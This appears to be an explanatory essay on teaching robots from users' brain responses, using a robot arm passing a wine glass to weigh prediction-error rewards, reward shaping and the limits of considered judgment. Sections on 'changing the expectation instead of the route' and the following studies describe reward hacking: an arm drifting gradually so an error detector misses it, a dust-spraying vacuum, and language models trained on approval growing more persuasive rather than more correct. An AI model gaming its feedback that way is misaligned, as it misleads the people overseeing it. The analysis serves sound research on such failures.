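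The average push on the arm towards the wide route is the feedback for a wide trip minus the feedback for a close one. Suppose the arm goes wide only 10% of the time. A user who gives the plain values pushes it by 1 − (−1) = 2. A user who gives advantages also pushes it by 1.8 − (−0.2) = 2, because the user's expectation cancels. Praise for the wide route fades as the arm adopts it, but this does no harm because COACH needs praise only to change behaviour, not to maintain it.

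This works only if the feedback includes praise as well as blame. A detector that registers only blame gives zero feedback for the wide trip, so when the arm almost always takes the wrong route, the push shrinks to 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. When the arm already goes wide 90% of the time and hardly needs correcting, the push is 1.8. If the arm never goes wide, COACH can't correct it even when the feedback includes praise, because the user never sees the better route.

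An earlier method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward for the action. It estimates that reward and chooses the action with the highest estimate. When feedback fades, its estimates become misleading. If the user's responses to the close route go from −2 to −0.27 over ten trips, an estimate that follows them will rise, as if the route had nearly stopped being a problem.

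The researchers demonstrated the same failure with praise, on a small wheeled robot. They trained it with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

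The robot demonstration is informal, since one of the researchers trained the robot in a scenario they had constructed to expose the problem. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can itself behave suboptimally under three types of feedback, including advantages, and proved that a modified version converges under all three. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of learning from feedback such as brain signals, describes COACH and its assumption that feedback depends on the machine's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues' evidence for the assumption, though, comes from people moving a slider, who could praise the dog as easily as scold it.

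### Does silence mean acceptance?

Some systems that learn from brain signals treat the absence of an error-related potential (ErrP) as approval. In *To Err Is Human* (Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, 2007), three people watched a cursor that moved towards its target 80% of the time. The learning rule made the cursor's last move less likely in that situation if the decoder detected an ErrP, and more likely if it didn't. In a simulation based on the recordings, the rule found the right behaviour in about 40 moves, even though the decoder missed 27% to 41% of the errors, depending on the person. Early on, a single missed error could raise the probability of a wrong move from 0.5 to 0.8.

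The rule worked because most errors still produced a detectable response. Chavarriaga and Millán's later decoder detected no error after 24% of wrong moves and 63% of correct ones. If a move is equally likely to be right or wrong, detecting no error lowers the probability that it was wrong from 50% to about 28%. But once the user fully expects a bad move, their response to it may look like the response to a correct one. If so, the decoder would detect no error equally often after right and wrong moves, and the probability would stay at 50%.

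The lack of a response is evidence of acceptance only to the extent that the person would have responded if they objected. This also applies to deliberate feedback, since a user may stop pressing a button that never seems to change anything.

The user may really have stopped objecting, which raises a further difficulty. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, since the fox's wants have shifted to fit what he can get, through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training yourself to want what is possible, and with changing your mind because you have learned something.

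A user whose arm never takes the wide route may sincerely come to feel that the close route is fine. Another may reach the same view after seeing thousands of trips without a broken glass. A third may still dislike the route but expect nothing better. The signed error is zero for all three, because the gap between value and expectation closes whether the expectation falls to −1 or the value of the close route rises to +1.

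If the arm unexpectedly went wide, the signed error would be +2 for the resigned user and zero for someone who now liked both routes equally. A two-sided signal could therefore distinguish them, but a one-sided detector would respond to neither.

Neither kind of signal would identify the fox, and asking it wouldn't help, since the fox would say that the grapes are sour and believe it. Elster treats reversibility as a clue, because a preference that came from learning tends to survive when better options appear, whereas one that adapted to a lack of options may revert. The arm could take the wide route on half of its trips for a month and then let the user choose. If the user picked the wide route, their earlier contentment probably came more from the arm's habits than from learning that the glass was safe.

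## Would a machine trained on these responses learn to be good or only predictable?

A user who prefers the wide route but no longer expects the arm to take it may produce no error response when the arm takes the close one. Whether an arm trained on this user's brain responses would ever improve depends on what the responses measure and how an engineer turns them into a reward. With only two routes, we can work this out for each kind of reward. The numbers are illustrative and show which route a reward favors, but not how strongly it would favor that route in a real kitchen.

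### When the reward is low surprise

Suppose the response measures only surprise, and the arm's reward is the negative of that surprise, ln *p*(*o*). If the user expects the close route with probability 0.9, a close trip earns −0.11 and a wide trip −2.30, so the arm keeps taking the close route even though the user dislikes it. If the user had expected the wide route with probability 0.9, the same arm would have kept to the wide one, so the reward favours whatever the arm already does.

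An arm that plans ahead has the same problem. If it switched to the wide route for good, the user would be less surprised each time and would eventually expect that route as firmly as they used to expect the close one. But the surprise would add up in the meantime. Suppose that after each trip the user's probabilities move a fifth of the way towards what just happened. Switching would then produce a total surprise of about 7.1, compared with about 0.5 for staying with the close route.

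An engineer could mix surprise with the user's evaluation. Let *w* be the weight on surprise:

*r* = *w* ln *p*(*o*) + (1 − *w*) *v*(*o*).

The wide route is worth 2 more than the close one, but the close route is less surprising by 2.30 − 0.11 = 2.20 (calculated before rounding). The close route therefore earns more when 2.20*w* > 2(1 − *w*), or when *w* exceeds about 0.48. This threshold depends on how sure the user is.

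| Probability the user gives the close route | Weight on surprise above which the close route wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.22 |

The result therefore depends on how long the arm has been taking the close route before it starts to learn. With a weight of 0.4, the arm would switch to the wide route if its user were 90% sure it would take the close one, but would keep taking the close route if the user were 99% sure.

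### When the detector misses pleasant surprises

Now suppose the response tracks signed prediction error, but the detector picks up only negative errors. If the arm goes wide on a share *g* of its trips and the user has learned to expect this, the expected value is 2*g* − 1. A wide trip is a pleasant surprise, which the detector misses, so its reward is 0. A close trip has a signed error of −2*g* and happens on a share 1 − *g* of trips, so the average reward per trip is −2*g*(1 − *g*).

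| Share of wide trips | Average value to the user | Average reward to the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.18 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 90% | +0.8 | −0.18 |
| 100% | +1.0 | 0 |

An arm that always takes the preferred route loses nothing, but neither does one that always takes the disliked route, so the reward doesn't distinguish the best behaviour from the worst. An arm that takes the preferred route 90% of the time loses 0.18 a trip, which is worse than always taking the disliked one.

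An arm also loses reward when it changes a habit. If an arm that always goes close takes the wide route once, the user's expected value rises from −1 to −0.6. The next close trips then have errors of −0.4, −0.32, −0.26 and so on, adding up to −2. An arm that always goes wide also loses 2 if it goes close once. With a two-sided signal, the first arm's +2 from the wide trip would cancel the later negative errors.

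An arm that considers only the current trip does somewhat better, since it gets stuck only if it never tries the wide route.

If part of the response is a reaction to a broken standard, which doesn't fade with familiarity, the arm gets the most reward by always going wide. It may still not learn to do this through small improvements. Suppose the standard accounts for a quarter of a full-strength response of 2, and signed error for the rest. The arm then loses 0.50 a trip if it always goes close, 0.59 if it goes wide a tenth of the time, and nothing if it always goes wide, so its reward falls when it first starts going wide. Going wide more often always raises the reward only if the standard accounts for at least half of the response. The experiments with knots and virtual hands suggest that both parts exist, but they don't show the proportions in a single decoder's output.

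### When a prediction error is a safe reward

A more favourable case comes from research on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a machine learn faster. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour if they are chosen carelessly. In an early example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting it.

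Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the machine moves from *s* to *s*′, the extra reward is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Whatever potentials the engineer chooses, the best policy stays the same. They also showed that any other kind of extra reward can lead to worse policies unless the engineer makes further assumptions about the task.

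The proof is short. Suppose the machine goes from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub> and then to an end point *s*<sub>2</sub>. The extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)) + γ(γΦ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) = γ²Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

The middle potential cancels out because the machine gains it on arrival and loses it on the next step. The potential of an end point must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. That term depends only on where the machine started, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

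A signed prediction error has this form. Let *V*(*s*) be the value the user expects from situation *s* onwards. As the trip unfolds, the error at each step is

δ = *v* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

which is the value of what just happened, plus what the user now expects, minus what they expected before. This is the user's own evaluation *v* with an extra reward whose potential is *V*. So if the user's expectations stay fixed, an arm trained on the full signed error has the same best policy as one trained on the evaluation itself. The expectations can even be completely wrong.

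The user's expectations change as they watch the arm, but change alone doesn't break the guarantee. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to potentials that vary over time, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to potentials that depend on the situations the agent has already visited. Both extensions require the machine to lose on the next step the same amount it gained on arrival. A person who is learning doesn't meet this requirement. They may expect 0.5 when the arm reaches a certain point, revise that to 0.3 because of what the arm then does, and use the lower number the next time the arm gets there. The gain and the loss then no longer cancel, and the difference between them depends on the arm's behaviour.

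The effect is large over many trips. Under the simple updating rule, the errors sum to the total change in the user's expectation divided by the learning rate *a*. If later rewards count fully (γ = 1), the whole signal is therefore just a difference in potentials and contains no separate evaluation. With *a* = 0.2, an arm that switches from always close to always wide gains 10, whether it makes a hundred more trips or a thousand. For the user, the switch is worth 2 a trip, or 2,000 over a thousand trips. If the wide route takes longer and reduces the arm's reward by more than 0.01 a trip, the arm gets more reward over the thousand trips by staying close.

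Some learning algorithms reuse stored rewards, which with a live user might reflect what that user expected weeks ago. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, considers how such stored experience affects the guarantees. It describes as unresolved the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains.

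### Changing the expectation instead of the route

If expectations affect the reward, an arm can raise its reward by changing what the user expects. It can repeat a bad habit consistently, as in the table above, or change so slowly that no single trip stands out.

Suppose the arm can choose any clearance between the two routes, so a trip can be worth anything from +1 to −1. As before, the detector reports an error when the signed error is below −0.5, and *a* is 0.2. If a trusted arm switches from wide to close overnight, the first error is −2 and the detector catches it. If the arm moves a little closer each time, so that each trip is worth 0.1 less than the last, the errors run −0.10, −0.18, −0.24 and so on, levelling off just above −0.5. After 20 trips the arm is brushing past the glass and the detector has reported nothing, because it ignores small errors. With the full signal, moving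 gradually wouldn't help the arm, because the errors would add up to −10 however it made the change.

There is some evidence that people's brains respond little to gradual changes. In an experiment from Aldini's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Prediction-Error Negativity in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, 11 people used a robot arm to move a cursor towards a target. The arm resisted, either suddenly or smoothly, at the target, where people expected it, or at an invisible obstacle, where they didn't. Unexpected sudden resistance produced a negative wave in most people. Unexpected smooth resistance produced no visible wave, and neither did expected resistance. A classifier could partly tell smooth obstacles from ordinary movements, so the brain may have registered something, though a decoder could still miss it.

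The arm could also warn the user by always slowing down before it takes the close route, so that the near miss wouldn't be a surprise. The disappointment would move to the moment the arm slowed, just as the monkeys' dopamine response moved from the juice to the tone. A decoder that reads only the half second after the near miss would then detect nothing. And because busy people produce weaker error responses, an arm could get more reward by taking the close route while the user is cooking.

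An arm wouldn't need to plan any of this, because training strengthens whatever happened to raise the reward. *Neuroadaptation in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Singh, Liu and Lin, 2023) gives a standard example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for absorbing dust and so sprays dust out to absorb it again. Systems that learn from people's stated judgments have a similar problem. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training language models on human approval made them better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. Involuntary responses may have an advantage over stated approval, because people can't be talked into withholding them. But people can get used to things, which is enough for the tricks above to work.

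Two limits make an arm less likely to learn to lower its user's expectations in practice. It can learn this only if its algorithm connects its current behaviour with rewards that arrive many trips later, and many algorithms treat each trip as a separate episode. A system trained on old recordings can't influence anyone's expectations, because nobody is watching it learn. Neither limit prevents the arm from getting stuck in a bad habit, since that requires no planning.

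### Why predictability might be worth having

People have reasons to value predictability, even though it has so far looked like a poor substitute for good behaviour. Someone who knows the arm will pass close to the glass can put a hand on the glass to keep it from being knocked over.

However, observers need more than predictability. In 2013, the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the left one. A straight path is more predictable, but a path that swings out to the left shows earlier which cup the arm is reaching for. Rewarding low surprise at each moment might train the arm not to swing out, even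 though the user would probably find the swing helpful.

Avoiding surprise can also lead to useful behavior in an unstable environment. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained software agents whose only reward was ln *p*(*s*), where *p* was the agent's own estimate of how likely a situation *s* was, based on what it had seen so far in that episode. In the block-stacking game Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows almost perfectly, because a messy, growing pile produces more new situations than a clear board. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs and to keep a simulated human figure from falling off a cliff.

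The researchers call such environments unstable, meaning that disruptive things happen unless the agent prevents them. They warn that in static environments an agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise, and they expect the method to do poorly on most Atari games. A robot arm next to a wine glass is somewhere in between. If the close route never causes an accident, both routes eventually become equally predictable, so switching to the wide one isn't worth the initial surprise. But suppose the arm knocks the glass over once in 50 trips on the close route and never on the wide one. The accidents add about 0.10 of surprise per trip on average, so the switch makes up for its initial surprise after about 70 trips. A reward for low surprise can therefore teach an arm to avoid accidents, but not to avoid something the user merely dislikes.

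One of the agents did learn to accept surprise early on. In a game with pursuing enemies, it searched for doors whose location changed each time, because they led to a safe, predictable room. Berseth and colleagues explain that an agent's actions also change its beliefs about what is likely, so it learns to seek situations that make later ones less surprising. This foresight would be less welcome if the beliefs belonged to a human observer, because the agent would be learning to manage the observer's expectations.

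The source of the expectations matters a great deal. When the researchers started the Tetris agent's estimate from a board pattern chosen by a person, the agent tried to recreate the pattern. In the same way, a user whose expectations came from watching a careful waiter would steer a surprise-avoiding arm towards careful behaviour. Surprise also helps as a small addition to another reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that in a simulation of energy use, the best weight on a surprise term added to a full-strength task reward was about 0.12. In the arm example, if the user is 90% sure of the close route, that route scores higher only when the same kind of term has a weight above 0.91. The two rewards are on different scales, so the comparison is rough.

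### Did people prefer the robot that surprised them less?

Achanccaray and colleagues report a preference for the more predictable industrial arm, and Aldini's thesis describes the experiment behind it in full. The experiment concerns singularities, positions such as a fully straightened elbow in which an arm can't move freely in every direction. Near these positions, the control software adds resistance that the person guiding the arm by hand can feel.

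Fourteen people compared two settings and could switch between them freely. The fast setting resisted briefly as the arm approached a singularity and not at all as it moved away. The slow setting built up resistance more gradually, in both directions. Twelve people preferred the fast setting. Among the 12 people with usable EEG, the signal was on average stronger with the slow setting in the frequency ranges that the researchers associated with error responses.

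This agrees with the idea that people like predictable robots, but the two settings also felt different. One participant who preferred the fast setting said it gave less resistance and more control. An arm that pulls back when someone tries to move it away is annoying even if they expect it. The researchers also inferred predictability from the EEG and never measured it separately, so the result can't show that the EEG tracks predictability rather than discomfort.

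The match was also weaker for individuals. Two people preferred the slow setting although it produced the stronger response in them, and one preferred the fast setting although it produced the stronger response. Choosing the setting with the weaker response would therefore have identified the preference of at most 9 of the 12 people, while guessing that everyone preferred the fast setting would have been right for 10. The difference means little in a sample this small, but the results give no reason to think that a robot could learn one person's preference from this signal. *Prediction-Error Negativity to Assess Singularity Avoidance Strategies in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the conference paper on the experiment, says only that a lack of predictability "might have an impact on human preference".

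### Robots that learned from live responses

The same laboratory then let the robot adjust its own resistance while people guided it. A decoder trained on the earlier experiment with the invisible obstacle classified the EEG every 1.2 seconds as unexpected sudden resistance, unexpected smooth resistance or neither. In Aldini's first test, with five people, EEG alpha activity was lower at the end than at the start in four of them. Activity at 4 to 8 cycles per second, the rhythm usually associated with errors, showed no consistent change. The test did not include a comparison with a robot whose settings stayed fixed.

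Singh and colleagues repeated the idea with 14 people and usable EEG from 12. The robot received +100 when the decoder found no conflict between what the person expected and what the robot did, +50 for a slow conflict and −100 for a sudden one. A robot could therefore earn a steady positive reward by departing smoothly from what the person expected. The reward did not measure whether the person liked the result.

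As the session went on, low-frequency activity, including the 4 to 8 Hz rhythm, weakened. The researchers conclude that the robot learned to cause less conflict, and say they saw no similar change when the settings were fixed. But the fixed condition also showed a significant overall change over time (p = 0.033, compared with 0.026 for the learning robot), and they report no direct test of the difference between the two conditions. The participants may have become used to the robot, or bored, which the researchers acknowledge the task could cause.

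The researchers say that participants preferred the learning robot for safety and control but also felt "highly frustrated" by it, which the researchers attribute to its constant changes. Aldini had foreseen that adapting a robot to make it more predictable can have the opposite effect, because people have to keep revising their expectations of it.

Singh and colleagues report that the robot's algorithm generally moved towards the upper end of its permitted range, with differences between people, and they call the learned settings the participants' preference. But the upper end corresponds to the slow setting that 12 of 14 people had rejected in Aldini's comparison, and the lower end is close to the fast setting they had liked. This doesn't prove that the robot learned the wrong settings, because nobody asked these participants to compare them with the fast one. The decoder was also unreliable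 and had learned from a simpler task. Still, the algorithm reduced its measure of conflict while moving away from the setting most people had chosen in Aldini's comparison.

The best evidence that a robot can learn correct behavior comes from the gesture experiment in Bremen. When Kim and colleagues trained their decoder, the simulated robot made the wrong movement only 11% of the time, so the decoder could have learned to detect rare events. But the robot then had to learn three movements from scratch, and a robot choosing at random would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. A decoder that detected only rarity would then have rewarded correct movements less than wrong ones, yet the robot ended up right in most trials. The random phase was probably short, though, and people who had just watched a mostly correct robot may have kept expecting correct movements, so the decoder could still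 have been detecting violated expectations.

A test with preferences instead of right answers would need people who have become used to something they dislike. One group could spend a week with an arm that always takes the close route, and another with an arm that always goes wide. Everyone would say beforehand which route they prefer. Each arm would then try both routes and learn from its user's live brain responses. If both arms moved to the route their user preferred, the signal would be good enough to learn preferences from. If each arm went back to the route its user was used to, it would have learned only to be predictable.

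## What do brain responses capture that considered judgment misses, and the reverse?

If asked, a user who has grown used to the arm's close route could say that it no longer surprises them but that they still dislike it. An error response doesn't separate surprise from dislike. But answering takes time and effort, people can lie, and they sometimes defend choices they never made. Brain responses can partly make up for these weaknesses, as engineers hope.

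### Linking a complaint to a moment

If a user says after a four-second trip that it was bad, that rating doesn't show whether the problem was the fast start, the near miss or the bump when the arm set the cup down. An ErrP usually follows its cause within about half a second, so a decoder can give a low reward to only the near miss. A button press could also mark the moment, but Xu and colleagues' online workers missed many of the mistakes when they had to press keys.

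This advantage depends on the mistake having a clear beginning, which many mistakes lack. Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating robotic actions*, recorded 16 people with no surgical experience watching a robot practise keyhole surgery on a model torso. The robot had to press a rod, standing in for a scalpel, against a marked spot on an organ. A light on the spot went out if the robot pressed hard enough and stayed on if it missed or pressed too lightly. Each person saw 1,000 clips of 1.5 seconds, 35% of which showed a failure, and silently judged each one good or bad.

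The usual early error response did not appear. A decoder had an AUC of 0.60 using roughly the first 0.7 seconds of EEG and 0.58 using the next stretch. It did best, at 0.67, using the signal from 1.35 to 2 seconds after the clip began, mostly after the clip had ended. Viewers had to judge every clip, so the decoder may have detected a finished judgment instead of a reaction to the rod missing. It may also have detected a reaction to the light, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected the signal. They recommend using these late signals to train robots but warn that they may arrive too late to stop a robot.

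For the wine glass, a late signal of this kind would alert the arm that something about the trip was wrong. A spoken complaint would do the same and could include the reason.

### Differences too small to describe

A user may feel slightly better about six centimetres of clearance than about five without being able to say so. In several tasks the ErrP grows with the size of an error, so it might register such differences where a yes-or-no answer can't. But Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, found that the response also depends on how well the individual can perceive the error.

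*Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026) tested how the brain responds when people miss a small error. Participants used a small joystick to steer a cursor straight to a target, and in half of the trials the computer bent the cursor's path by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees. After each trial, the 16 people in one group said whether they had noticed a change. The late positive wave of the error-related potential (ErrP) grew with the angle, but it was much smaller when people missed the error.

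| Angle | Share of errors missed | Size of wave when missed | Size of wave when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 63% | 0.12 µV | 0.47 µV |
| 6 degrees | 21% | 0.43 µV | 1.46 µV |

The wave after a missed error of 6 degrees was nearly as large as the wave after a noticed error of 3 degrees. So some information about the size of an error might show up in the EEG even when the person reports nothing. But the responses varied a lot between people. Some of the "missed" errors may also have been partly noticed, because anyone with a faint suspicion still had to answer yes or no.

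A second group of 16 received feedback that depended on whether a decoder had detected an ErrP. Over five days, the share of 3-degree errors this group noticed rose from 31% to 53%. In the first group, whose feedback depended on their own answers, it fell from 50% to 37%. Used this way, the brain signal helped people notice more instead of replacing their judgment. However, the second group started much lower, and the difference between the groups on the last day was only marginally significant (p = 0.058).

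Researchers have long disputed whether the brain registers errors that a person never notices. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that the early negative wave was as large after mistakes people missed as after mistakes they reported. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* calls this the "prevailing dogma" and questions it. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* cites several studies that found a larger wave after noticed errors and several that didn't. According to *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, people can also be aware of a mistake without producing the early wave.

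The later signal seems to follow awareness more closely. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, a classifier using single-trial EEG predicted with 64% accuracy whether people had noticed their own mistakes, where chance was 50%. The information came from the part of the scalp where the late positive wave is strongest. So when someone watches a robot, the late wave mostly requires them to notice a problem. The early wave might reveal an objection they aren't aware of, but the evidence for this is disputed.

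### Taking the profit out of lying

An involuntary signal may also be harder to fake than an answer. Krajbich et al. (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, applied this idea to a long-standing problem in economics. Everyone in an apartment building benefits from a security guard, whether or not they help pay for one. If the building charges residents according to how much they say the guard is worth to them, each has a reason to understate it, and the building may not hire a guard who would have been worth the cost.

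Economists have proved that rules based only on what people report can't fully solve this problem. No such rules can always pick the best option while also making honesty each person's best strategy whatever others do, covering the cost, and ensuring that nobody expects to lose by taking part.

Krajbich et al. used brain scans to help set taxes in a game about an imaginary public good. Ten people played 50 rounds in an fMRI scanner. In each round, they saw what the good was worth to them, either a low value ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). They then learned the size of their group (5 to 25 people) and the cost of the good ($5 per member), and reported their value as low or high. A classifier predicted the value from their brain activity. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost, and anyone whose report disagreed with the classifier paid a higher tax.

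Even a poor classifier can make this work. In a simplified version, suppose a lie saves the person an amount *s*, a disagreement with the classifier costs a penalty *F*, and the classifier is right with probability *a*. An honest person pays the penalty with probability 1 − *a* and a liar with probability *a*, so honesty pays when

(2*a* − 1)*F* > *s*.

If the classifier is right 60% of the time, any penalty more than five times the saving is large enough. At 50%, no penalty is large enough, because the classifier does no better than chance.

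People almost always reported their values honestly, misreporting low values 3.5% of the time and high values 0.5% of the time. The arrangement, which used a brain signal, produced 93% of the greatest possible benefit. In theory, the best rules without such a signal would produce 23%.

But the classifier was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which in a sample of 10 is hard to distinguish from guessing. People were honest because they believed it worked. The researchers had told them that it was right 60% of the time in an earlier experiment, and the participants guessed 64%. They received no feedback during the game that might have changed their minds. This fits the theory, in which a person's incentive depends on how accurate they think the classifier is. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people tell the truth when they expect a machine to catch them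 lying than that a scan can reveal what they value. The researchers also assigned the values, so the classifier only had to tell whether someone had just seen a large number or a small one.

Real public goods may be harder to value with brain scans. In a Caltech press release, the researcher Antonio Rangel imagined scanning a random sample of people instead of holding a vote on a new highway. But Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, found that the values people stated for environmental proposals did not correlate with activity in the brain's valuation areas, though that activity does track preferences for more familiar goods. Either the stated values weren't real valuations, or people value a clean river in a way that these areas don't track, and the scans can't show which.

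People can also fake involuntary responses. Krajbich et al. warn that their method might fail if people could interfere with the technology. In 2004, the psychologist Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this kind of interference on a lie detector that looks for the P300, the brain wave that follows a rare event someone is watching for. They taught people to react secretly to unimportant items, for instance by wiggling a toe, so that those items produced a P300 too. Detection of guilty participants fell from 82% to 18%. If the later part of the ErrP is a delayed P300, as some researchers think, a user could probably disguise it in a similar way.

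### When people are busy or don't know what to look for

John, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*, ran the mental arithmetic experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues describe. The 24 participants solved arithmetic problems ranging from 9 − 1 to 423 − 187 while guiding a robot arm, which an invisible obstacle sometimes stopped abruptly. Harder problems weakened both the early negative brain wave and the later positive one.

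John and colleagues interpret the weaker brain response as reduced awareness of the error. But the screen also went black when the arm stopped, so people could hardly have missed the error. The response may therefore shrink even when a person knows that something has gone wrong. Participants also rated their frustration higher as the sums got harder. Some of that frustration surely came from the arithmetic, but an engineer would still have been wrong to take the weaker response as a sign of contentment.

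The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. A neural network could estimate the size of the coming error response from the two seconds of EEG before the arm stopped. A robot could use such an estimate to tell when its user is overloaded, and then avoid treating a weak response as approval.

People also need to know what a mistake looks like. *Electrocortical signatures of detecting errors in the actions of others* (2016) compared expert pianists, musicians who play other instruments and people without musical training while they watched silent videos of piano playing, some of it wrong. The pianists were better at detecting the errors and showed a larger late positive wave. Likewise, a user who thinks a wine glass is cheap may barely react to a near miss that would horrify the person who inherited it.

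Considered judgment has the same weakness at first, since someone who can't read music can't spot a wrong note by thinking harder. But they can check the score or ask a pianist, and then object to a mistake they didn't notice when it happened.

### What only considered judgment can take into account

People can change their judgment of an action when they learn the reason for it. Suppose the arm squeezes past the glass because the wider route crosses a burner that the user doesn't know is on. The user's brain responds to the near miss. After learning about the burner, the user approves of the route, but the decoder has already recorded an error.

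A momentary response is even less able to capture delayed effects. If the arm lifts every cup for a user recovering from an injury, the user's own shoulder may weaken over several months. No single lift goes wrong, and each may be exactly what the user wanted at the time. The user can recognise the harm only by comparing their strength now with their strength before.

A third example concerns other people. The wide route may bring the arm's motor close to a wall, where the noise wakes a neighbour's baby. The user can't hear the baby, but may decide that the close route is better after dark once the neighbour has complained. Brain signals can still reflect other people's interests. Hare, Camerer and colleagues (2010), in *Value Computations in Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Charitable Decision Making*, found that when people chose donations to charities, a value signal at the front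 of the brain drew on regions involved in thinking about others. But those people were considering a charity, while a user watching a cup may not be thinking about the neighbours.

People can also judge events they never witnessed. If a robot arm breaks a glass and tidies up the pieces while its user is at work, no EEG can capture the user's reaction as it happens. The user may well produce a brain response on hearing about the accident, but nothing in that response connects their dismay to the movement that broke the glass.

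### Defending a choice you didn't make

All this assumes that people know their own preferences. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, but in 3 of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. In some trials, the experimenter also asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including those who later said they had suspected something, the share was still no more than about a quarter.

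People who accepted a swapped photograph as the one they had picked often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he had picked a woman because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later experiment, when people who had accepted a swapped photograph chose again, they tended to prefer the face they had been given. A robot that misreported its user's earlier choices might therefore change what the user prefers.

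One objection to the evidence from choice blindness is that the choices hardly mattered, since people may not form much of a preference between two strangers' faces in a few seconds. A stronger objection comes from a 2013 experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues. They repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. So choice blindness is good evidence that quick explanations are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that careful judgments are.

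Repeating the experiment with EEG would be useful. If people produced an error response to the wrong photograph and then defended the photograph, the EEG would have recorded something their explanation left out. I would guess the response would be weak, because the late wave was small when Liu and colleagues' participants overlooked a bent path.

### Objecting without a reason

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes a different failure. In an unpublished study from 2000, he and two colleagues interviewed 30 students about stories meant to be offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict,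 and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and he argues that people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Haidt's critics doubt that the students had no reasons. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that people tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' actions were harmless. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson points out that an action can be wrong because it was reckless, even if it turned out well. But in 2017, Cillian McHugh and colleagues found that some people do admit to having no reason for their verdict. The effect is probably real, but less common than Haidt's interviews suggest.

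Jacobson's point applies to the wine glass. A user who objects to the close route may have no answer when someone points out that the arm has never broken anything. Their objection could still be sound, because a trip can be risky even if the glass survives. The user's quick reaction might then be a better guide to what they care about than the reasons they can give. But a quick reaction can also come from prejudice or habit, and the EEG would not distinguish those from a sound objection.

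### Wanting something without liking it

A brain signal related to reward need not reflect enjoyment either. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. He measures liking in rats by their facial reactions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. When Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

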